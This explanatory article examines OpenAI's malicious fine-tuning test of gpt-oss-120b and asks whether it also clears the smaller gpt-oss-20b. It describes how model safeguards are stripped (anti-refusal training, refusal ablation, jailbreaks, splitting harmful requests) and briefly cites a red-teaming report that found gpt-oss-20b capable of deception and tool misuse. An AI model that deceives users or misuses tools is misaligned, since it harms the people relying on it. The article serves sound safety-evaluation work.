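# Malicious fine-tuning tests of open-weight models: does testing only the largest model cover the smaller ones?

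## Open-weight model families and why they are tested after fine-tuning

Malicious fine-tuning (MFT) is a safety test for AI models that a developer plans to publish for anyone to download. Before the release, the developer's staff train the model further, trying to make it as dangerous as they can in a field such as biology, and then measure what it can do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), when the company released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. They applied it only to the larger model. Many developers publish models in families of several sizes, and a thorough MFT test is expensive, so developers may be tempted to test only the largest model and assume its result covers the others.

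### Open weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program uses the weights to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the values of the weights, which store everything the model has learned.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send text in and get text back, and the company can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and change them. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares such a model to a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". (The term differs from "open source", which refers to published source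 code. A model can be both.)

Open weights let outside researchers study models close to the best available, and give people who defend computer systems a tool that no company can switch off. But they also remove most of the means by which a developer can correct a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI stopped offering the model, existing copies would keep working. The developer of an open-weight model therefore makes its release decision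 once, using the evidence it has gathered by then.

### Training and retraining

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and its weights are adjusted to reduce its errors. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. OpenAI pre-trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge, after filtering out some hazardous material, especially on biosecurity. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons through problems, uses tools such as a web browser, and refuses certain requests.

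Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much narrower body of material. One of its two main forms is supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer supplies example prompts with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more likely. The trainer needs to have the answers already, but a stronger model can write them, a practice known as distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples generated by state-of-the-art models.

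In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores, so no example answers are needed. This suits problems whose solutions are easier to check than to write, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. It tends to use more computing power per example because the model has to generate many attempts. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning for their malicious fine-tuning.

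Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the modified model uses W + BA. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, the trainer adjusts only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6 percent as many. BA can then change W in at most eight independent directions, which is more limited than adjusting all of W but enough for many purposes. *TamperBench* (2026), a system for testing how well a model's safeguards withstand modification, counts LoRA among the methods that make modifying a model accessible.

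### Why a test of the released version understates the risk

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as recent examples. They consider refusal rates somewhat informative but see a key flaw in measuring the version the developer released, which a determined attacker need not use.

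Refusals are easy to remove. *TamperBench* builds on experiments in which fine-tuning on only a few harmful examples suppressed them, and on others in which harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. Some attacks skip retraining and interfere with the model's internal representations instead. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make removing them burdensome. Filters that run alongside the model offer even less protection, because the person who runs the model can leave them out.

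Refusals also make it hard to measure what a model knows, because a refusal scores zero, just as a wrong answer does. The released gpt-oss scored about zero on a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline.

Elicitation is any method, whether training, tools or repeated attempts, of getting a model to show the most it can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for judging severe risks, commits it to elicitation that approximates what an adversary could extract, and gives fine-tuning as the example for cases where the weights will be public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats analysis of harms under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of an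 open-weight model. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from a model, since tools and techniques keep improving. A company can retest either kind of model later and add protections to a closed one, but the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded remain available.

Malicious fine-tuning (MFT) has two parts. Anti-refusal training makes a model answer requests that it would otherwise decline. In the gpt-oss test, this meant rewarding answers that complied with unsafe prompts. The resulting model, often called "helpful-only", has roughly the same knowledge as before but no longer refuses to share it. Domain training raises the model's skill in one field by training it on that field's problems and with its tools. Wallace and colleagues point out that domain training need not look malicious. Knowledge of biology and of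 computer security has good and bad uses, so someone who fine-tunes a model for general science or for defending networks may raise its dangerous capabilities as a by-product.

The difference between anti-refusal training and domain training matters when a model family contains several sizes. Anti-refusal training mostly uncovers ability a model already has, so the larger model should stay ahead wherever it was ahead before. Domain training adds ability, and how much each model will gain cannot be predicted from its starting ability alone.

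### The High threshold

OpenAI's framework sets thresholds against which a model's measured capabilities are compared. The April 2025 version, which applied to gpt-oss, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has a High threshold, defined generally as "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In the framework, "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

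In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful counterfactual assistance that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Almost every word in that definition does some work:

- A *novice* is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject, so a model that merely saves a trained virologist some time would not qualify.
- *Counterfactual* assistance is help beyond what the person could have had anyway, and the comparison is with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
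- *Known* threats exclude new ones. Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent falls under a higher threshold, Critical.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. For instance, it might carry out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets without human help, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

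Because no test measures these things directly, OpenAI runs proxy evaluations, such as questions about failed laboratory procedures, and sets scores that suggest a model may have reached the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff, then weighs the evidence as a whole. The group concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High in both biology and cybersecurity even after MFT. A conclusion that a model's tested capability is low enough for release may be called a clearance.

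A finding that a model is below High capability matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. OpenAI may deploy a closed model that has reached High if safeguards reduce the risk enough. The framework describes possible safeguards such as refusals that hold up under attack, monitoring of users, and access limited to people the company trusts. Fine-tuning defeats the refusals, and the company can't monitor or vet people who download the model. The safety case for an open-weight model therefore depends mostly on its low capability, and few other protections remain if that finding is wrong.

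The threshold is no longer distant. OpenAI treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, weeks before the gpt-oss release. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, and that it could not rule out Critical capability in a newer system. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is now rewriting the framework. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Future open-weight families will probably be closer to the threshold than gpt-oss was, so a small error in assessing one of their models could change whether it is judged to reach the threshold.

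### The gpt-oss family

In a family of models released together, the flagship is the largest and most capable model. In the gpt-oss family, the flagship is gpt-oss-120b, and gpt-oss-20b is a small variant. The names give the approximate number of parameters in billions, but they are misleading about how much the two models differ because of how both work.

A conventional language model uses nearly all of its weights to process each token. The gpt-oss models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the few highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer combines their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The division of labour among experts emerges in training and need not match human subjects such as chemistry or French.

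Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the weights it stores. Its active parameters are the share it uses to process each token, and they largely determine the amount of calculation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical description that accompanied the release, gives these figures, from which the last row follows:

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
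|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used for each token | 4 | 4 |
| Active share of total | about 4% | about 17% |

The flagship stores 5.6 times as many parameters as the small variant but uses only 1.4 times as many on each token. Most of the difference comes from the experts, because the flagship has far more of them but both models use the same number on each token.

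The models' ordinary test scores show a similarly uneven gap. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, OpenAI measured 98.7 percent for gpt-oss-20b and 97.9 percent for gpt-oss-120b, both with tools and at the highest reasoning setting. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5 percent without tools and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1 percent. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weaker results on knowledge-heavy tasks to its size. The larger model is clearly stronger on knowledge, but the two are about equal on some reasoning problems. Which comparison is the better guide to danger depends on whether a harmful task requires mainly knowledge or reasoning.

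For the MFT test, Wallace and colleagues write that they "focus on the more capable gpt-oss-120b", which they then call simply gpt-oss. Someone who reads only the abstract, which uses "gpt-oss" throughout, could reasonably think the findings cover both models. The model card is more explicit, naming gpt-oss-120b each time it describes the adversarial fine-tuning.

Under OpenAI's framework, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model that has stayed below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This provision does not appear to cover gpt-oss-20b, because the model card does not present it as a derivative of gpt-oss-120b. The card reports a training run of 2.1 million GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b.

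OpenAI's staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as hard as they could in the malicious fine-tuning (MFT) test and found it below the High capability threshold. Clearing gpt-oss-20b on the basis of that test therefore relies on an inference from a different model, which may not hold once somebody else has fine-tuned the smaller one.

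## How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and what it found

How dangerous a model can become depends partly on who retrains it, so a malicious fine-tuning test needs an assumed attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed a strong one: someone with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist training data, and a seven-figure budget in US dollars for computing time. This attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch. (Anyone who could would have little need of OpenAI's release.)

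To simulate an attacker, OpenAI's staff took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it further on the system the company uses for its own reasoning models. They expected gains in particular skills but no leap in general ability, because the model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. They trained it only for biology and cybersecurity. They judged the model to be far from the High threshold in AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI's framework tracks, and thought more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

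If OpenAI's own training system can't bring gpt-oss-120b to High, a hobbyist with the same weights and a few rented processors probably can't either. The test is weaker evidence about anyone with more resources. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the test's methods, notes that the threat model doesn't cover a start-up that does major retraining and publishes the new weights.

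Wallace and colleagues left OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to decide whether the model reached High. They set out to measure how gpt-oss-120b compared with models people could already use, and how far stronger elicitation could raise its scores. Their main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model that the company had already judged to be below High. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what a person might get from the public version by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

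### Biology

Wallace and colleagues made several versions of the model. One received only anti-refusal training, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. Another also received domain training, in which it practiced using a web browser while it reasoned, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. The domain training also included biology material from experts and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which early versions lagged furthest behind human experts. Putting some of this material together took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so the test assumed more expertise than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High would probably have.

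The main results come from four tests:

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the baseline, below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice answers that usually only people working in the field know | 80% | Below the baseline, one point above o3 |
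| ProtocolQA | A short written fix for an error in a published laboratory protocol | 54% | Below the baseline and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | The same for unpublished protocols from experts' own laboratory work | 36.4% | Below the baseline and o3 |

The 80 percent expert baseline on the tacit knowledge test is a group score, which OpenAI calculated by taking its experts' most common answer to each question. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 percent, and every model in the comparison did better than that. Whether gpt-oss-120b falls short of experts on this test therefore depends on whether it is compared with the group or with an individual.

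ProtocolQA gives a clearer result. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer its 108 questions, and every model scored below their median of 42 percent. There is also a higher baseline of 54 percent, which the paper describes as the experts' 80th percentile and the model card describes as their consensus. For TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for this release, 12 experts answered one question on each of 52 protocols, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4 percent. The experts wrote up protocols they had used in the laboratory that are not available online. If a protocol was adapted from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly, which makes it unlikely that a model had memorised the answers.

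The evidence that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High in biology is largely its weakness at finding faults in laboratory procedures. METR also singled out ProtocolQA, which tests this skill, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues had trained gpt-oss-120b specifically to close the gap, but it remained.

The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge means little. OpenAI's model card shows o3 ahead on that test too. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, while the card uses the released version. They warn that the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable.

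The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally outperformed the three other open-weight models, though often by very little. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and its differences from all three on the long-form questions were within the noise. Its lead was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench, and gpt-oss-120b already had that lead before any malicious fine-tuning.

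These comparisons help estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three rival models or give them the same tools, so the results probably understate what an attacker could do with those models and overstate what gpt-oss-120b adds. In the closest like-for-like comparison, which uses the released gpt-oss-120b without a browser, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched it on most tests.

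SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped with four more tests, which covered dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and tasks for AI agents, and its staff tested the model by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the fine-tuned model generally better than DeepSeek but less reliable and thorough than o3. The comparison with DeepSeek is somewhat uncertain because of how SecureBio connected DeepSeek to a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released too late for the assessment, but OpenAI later tested them internally and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b.

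Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, and less to the specialist biology material. Someone could also remove refusals from gpt-oss-20b and give it a browser, which OpenAI trained both models to use.

OpenAI ran two side experiments to look for other ways to raise the scores. In the first, the model answered each question many times and the researchers took the most common answer, which did not help. The second tested whether gpt-oss-120b was weaker at biology because OpenAI had removed biology material before pre-training, cutting several datasets by about half. The closed model o4-mini had no such reduction and matches gpt-oss-120b on general benchmarks, so it should have been better at biology if the cut had worked. Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and found the two about equal.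 They conclude that attackers may not gain much quickly by training the missing material back in. The result also suggests that the cut did little to protect the model.

### Cybersecurity

The main cybersecurity test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a deliberately vulnerable program, breaking a cipher or solving a similar puzzle. OpenAI sorts them by difficulty into high school, collegiate and professional levels. For the domain training, it used 264 challenges from the two easier levels and an unsorted set, and it kept the professional ones for the final test. The model could use a computer terminal with common security tools and a web browser. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions to the challenges, and they saw no cheating.

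A second test placed the model in five simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, where it had to explore each network and chain several steps together to reach a goal. OpenAI rates four of the ranges as easy and one as medium, and all are simpler than a real company's network. Neither test had a human baseline, but Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve every range and most of the challenges.

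Domain training slightly raised the score on professional challenges, but the gain may be due to chance because the new score was within the confidence interval of the original model's. The model card puts the trained version 3 percentage points below o3. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero without help. The paper implies that models had some success when the researchers supplied a rough plan, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario, even with hints.

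An attacker can also try again after a failure. OpenAI's usual measure already allows for this, as it counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. To estimate the effect of many more attempts, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and ten attempts with a 10 percent chance each would succeed at least once in about 65 percent of cases. If α is 0.5, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, that drops to about 28 percent.

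OpenAI used the fitted curve to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges. It calls this estimate naive. The label is fair because the formula approaches 100 percent by construction, so it assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge, including any that may be beyond it. How much the number of attempts matters also depends on the attacker. Someone searching open-source code for weaknesses on a private machine can fail hundreds of times without consequence, whereas hundreds of failed attempts on a live system are likely to attract attention.

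Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, and had it generate several possible next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points or would have raised gpt-oss-120b to o3's level.

OpenAI gives several reasons for the small gain in cybersecurity. The two changes that helped most in biology, anti-refusal training and browsing, helped little here. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to train away. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4 percent. Most of its failures also had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, and gave up too early on promising approaches. These weaknesses affect long tasks of any kind. OpenAI had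 already trained the model extensively on such tasks, so training on a few hundred security challenges was unlikely to fix them.

This explanation is plausible for gpt-oss-120b, but it depends on how much the model could still improve after its earlier training. The model card describes the same kind of post-training for gpt-oss-20b and gives no measure of how much either model could still improve.

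### What the test may have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to achieve more than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and uneven. The cybersecurity set had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers have obtained better results with software that helps a model track its progress and pass parts of a task to helper agents. They also did no further pre-training. Their experiment with o4-mini suggests that restoring the missing biology material would bring no quick gain, but they do not rule out that it would help.

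The estimate of marginal risk has several weaknesses. Some confidence intervals are several percentage points wide, and the ranking of the models changes from test to test. Most of the tests use harmless questions as proxies for steps that might hold back an attacker. The scores also don't measure properties, such as ease of fine-tuning, that could make one model more useful to an attacker than another.

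A low marginal risk can also be misleading over time. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look harmless by comparison, even though later models may eventually exceed the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

The comparison with o3 supported a clearance in 2025 because o3, one of the strongest closed models, was below High, so a weaker model was presumably below High too. The strongest models are no longer below High. When SecureBio assessed a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model exceeded all expert human scores on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra meets the framework's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, one level above High. A developer can therefore no longer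 show that its open-weight model is below High by showing that it is weaker than the best closed models.

### The outside review

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. It gave them an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and answered their questions for an hour. The fine-tuning results they saw at this stage came from o4-mini. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the reviewers' advice.

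METR describes its task as intentionally narrow. OpenAI's guidelines covered recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the elicitation or add tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days with obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. METR writes that it removed one passage about how the published paper differed from the draft at OpenAI's request, but that the approval process changed none of its conclusions.

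OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. Its more substantial changes included adding training exercises on faulty protocols, building TroubleshootingBench, reporting more clearly which failures were refusals, and showing how scores changed with repeated attempts. METR had also asked for checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of that test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI fixed the problem and retested all the models.

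OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations. The first was to pick the best of several outputs on every test, but OpenAI expected little additional gain from this. The second was to compare refusals in closed and open models. OpenAI thought this would be uninformative because closed models rarely refuse the harmless proxy questions. The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provides a signal the others do not. Every model was also clearly behind the experts on ProtocolQA, so dropping it might have made a finding of High more likely.

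METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, and by METR's count OpenAI implemented 8 of those 17. The 8 were five of seven recommendations on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, and one of three requests for information. OpenAI did not implement METR's only suggestion for a safeguard. METR also writes that, according to the model card, OpenAI implemented 9 of the 17. However, the card has no separate count for METR, and its figure of 9 refers to urgent recommendations from all the reviewers.

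The difference of one probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists this among the recommendations it implemented, but METR considers it only partly addressed because OpenAI has not published the criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR accepts that OpenAI fully implemented five of its six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth.

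Because the criteria are missing, outsiders don't know how far below High OpenAI placed gpt-oss-120b. They therefore can't tell whether gpt-oss-20b would have to become slightly or much more dangerous than the larger model to reach High.

METR also asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about attackers with few resources, and METR accepts the paper's description of the attacker as an answer. But that description gives the attacker a seven-figure budget, and OpenAI postponed estimating the cost. The test therefore doesn't measure what someone with a few thousand dollars could do with either model. None of METR's six urgent recommendations concerned gpt-oss-20b.

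### Which tests each model received

OpenAI did test gpt-oss-20b, but mostly for how it behaves as released. The model card and the paper describe these tests:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing disallowed requests | Yes | Yes |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) | Yes | Yes |
| Following a developer's instructions over a user's | Yes | Yes |
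| Factual accuracy and social bias | Yes | Yes |
| General benchmarks, including mathematics, science, coding and health | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous capability in biology and cybersecurity, as released | Yes | None reported |
| The same after anti-refusal training | Yes | None reported |
| The same after domain training | Yes | None reported |
| SecureBio's evaluation | Yes | None reported |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Unclear |

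The last row is unclear because the card gives these results for "the gpt-oss models". That could mean both sizes, or it could mean the released and anti-refusal versions of gpt-oss-120b, which are the two versions that Wallace and colleagues say OpenAI tested.

The smaller model's safeguards are somewhat weaker. In a set of difficult conversations, gpt-oss-20b avoided unsafe answers to requests about violent wrongdoing 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 81.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b. It resisted known jailbreaks in 96 to 98 percent of cases, about one or two points less than the larger model. When a user tried to override the system's instructions, it kept to them 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for the larger model. Fine-tuning can remove all these safeguards, so the results matter more to a business building a product on gpt-oss-20b than to an assessment of the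 worst an attacker could do. The smaller model comes close to the larger one on some general benchmarks of ability, but none of these was designed to measure dangerous skills.

Outsiders have also looked for flaws in gpt-oss-20b through a red-teaming competition, where people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. One participant's report on Ready Tensor describes five weaknesses, including deception and misuse of tools. This is a single account, and it too covers the model's behaviour, not how capable it could become after malicious training.

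Readers of OpenAI's launch announcement could easily overlook the difference between the two models' tests. OpenAI correctly names gpt-oss-120b as the model it adversarially fine-tuned. In the next sentence, it says that "gpt-oss models", meaning both sizes, perform comparably to its frontier models on internal safety benchmarks. A reader could easily take the fine-tuning test as support for this broader claim.

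Wallace and colleagues presented their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. The new abstract mentions no test of gpt-oss-20b, and in June 2026 the model card on OpenAI's safety site still described adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b alone. In 2025, they ended the abstract by writing that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. They ended the ICLR abstract by writing that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

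## The case that testing the flagship covers the whole family

Wallace and colleagues say they fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b because it is the more capable of the two models. They don't explain why that should be enough, but the reasoning is presumably that capability sets an upper limit on risk. If the strongest model in a family stays below a danger threshold even after experts have done all they can to strengthen it, the weaker models should too.

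### The upper-bound argument

Write C(m, b) for the capability that an attacker with budget b can reach using model m, in one field such as biology. The attacker budget covers money, hardware, data and skill, and the attacker can spend it on running the model as well as on modifying it. A bigger budget never lowers C, because nobody has to spend all of it. Let B be a very large budget, such as the seven-figure one in OpenAI's test, and let T be the threshold, such as High. The argument then rests on three premises:

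1. The evaluator's elicitation was thorough, and the flagship still stayed below the threshold: C(flagship, B) < T.
2. The models keep the same order after fine-tuning as before, so the small variant never exceeds the flagship's best: C(small, b) ≤ C(flagship, B) for every b up to B.
3. The threshold captures the harm of concern, so a model below T adds little to it.

If the elicitation and ordering premises hold, then C(small, b) ≤ C(flagship, B) < T for any budget b up to B, so no attacker with such a budget can bring the small variant to the threshold. If the threshold is also the right one, the small variant is safe enough to release.

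The ordering premise requires less than it may seem to. It holds if the small variant, on any budget, doesn't beat the flagship on the largest budget, so the small variant can still be the better choice for an attacker with little money. If $5,000 paid for a good deal of training on gpt-oss-20b but very little on gpt-oss-120b, the smaller model might perform better at that price. The argument would still work as long as the smaller model didn't beat the version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI trained with far greater resources. Showing that small models are cheaper to fine-tune is therefore not enough to refute the argument.

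The premises also don't have to hold exactly if the flagship is well below the threshold, T. Let M be the flagship's measured score, e the amount by which better elicitation would have raised it, and s any lead the small variant could have over the flagship's true best score. The small variant stays below the threshold if M + e + s < T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 60 and the measured score is 45, which leaves 15 points for both errors. If better elicitation would have added 5 points to the flagship's score, the small variant could beat that higher score by almost 10 points and still be below the threshold. Outsiders can't calculate this for gpt-oss because OpenAI's public framework defines High in words and gives no single score for it.

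The argument needs an upper bound on what the flagship can do, but OpenAI regards its test results as lower bounds, so the size of e matters. The best evidence that e is small is that OpenAI gained little from the additional elicitation methods it tried.

The threshold premise is most convincing in biology, where High means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. If gpt-oss-20b gives one novice no meaningful help, it gives a thousand novices none either, so it matters little how many people can afford to modify it. The argument is weaker if the model gives each person a little help, because small increases in the chance of success can add up across many attackers. The premise also does not cover lesser harms, such as fraud, which the High threshold was not designed to measure.

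Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. This is compatible with the upper-bound argument because, if the ordering premise holds, the flagship of such a family will reach High no later than the small variant, and testing the flagship will give the warning.

### Why the flagship should stay ahead

Before any malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b outscores gpt-oss-20b on almost every benchmark. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives both models' scores on 19 benchmark measures at three levels of reasoning effort, which makes 57 comparisons. The larger model scores higher in 55 of them. In the other two, one in mathematics and one in software engineering, it trails by less than a percentage point.

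The gap between the two models is especially wide on some tests that draw on specialist knowledge. On the hardest set of health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 30.0 percent at the highest reasoning level and gpt-oss-20b scored 10.8 percent. Wallace and colleagues think many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge about the world rather than from reasoning. If they are right, gpt-oss-20b is far behind in biology. It is less far behind in programming, which is closer to the skills that cybersecurity requires. On a benchmark of real software problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4 percent and gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7 percent.

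The models' design is another reason to expect the flagship to stay ahead. The flagship and gpt-oss-20b use internal representations of the same width and have the same number of attention heads in each layer, and the model card's figures imply that each expert in either model has about 25 million parameters. In principle, someone could set the flagship's weights so that 24 of its 36 layers, with 32 of the 128 experts in each, did the same calculations as gpt-oss-20b while the rest did nothing. So for anything gpt-oss-20b could learn to do, some setting of the flagship's weights would do it about as well.

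This shows that suitable weights exist, but an attacker or evaluator would also have to find them. Fine-tuning starts from the released weights and explores only some of the possible changes. A small variant could still overtake the flagship if its weights were a better starting point for learning a particular skill, or if the training method suited it better.

In Google's Gemma 4 family, the largest of the five models scores best on nearly every text benchmark, but the smaller ones don't always rank by size. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 31-billion-parameter model has the best score on 16 of 17 text benchmarks and is one point behind on the other. But on a hard test of work in a computer terminal, the 12-billion-parameter model beats a 26-billion-parameter one by 18 percent to 14. The 26-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.8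 billion parameters for each token. A developer that wants to test one model should therefore choose it by measured capability, not total size.

The ordering also holds only among models of roughly the same generation. Google DeepMind reports that the smallest Gemma 4 model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, roughly matches the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model. So a developer can't clear a new small model just because an older, larger flagship passed its tests.

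### Removing refusals at every size

All these scores come from models as their developers released them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, examines how removing a model's refusals affects the ordering. It covers Meta's Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

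They removed refusals in two ways. The first was to fine-tune the models, either on harmful requests with compliant answers or on harmless material, which can weaken safeguards by accident. The second, refusal ablation, needs no training. It finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights so the model can no longer produce that pattern.

Dombrowski and colleagues then estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two numbers:

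effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

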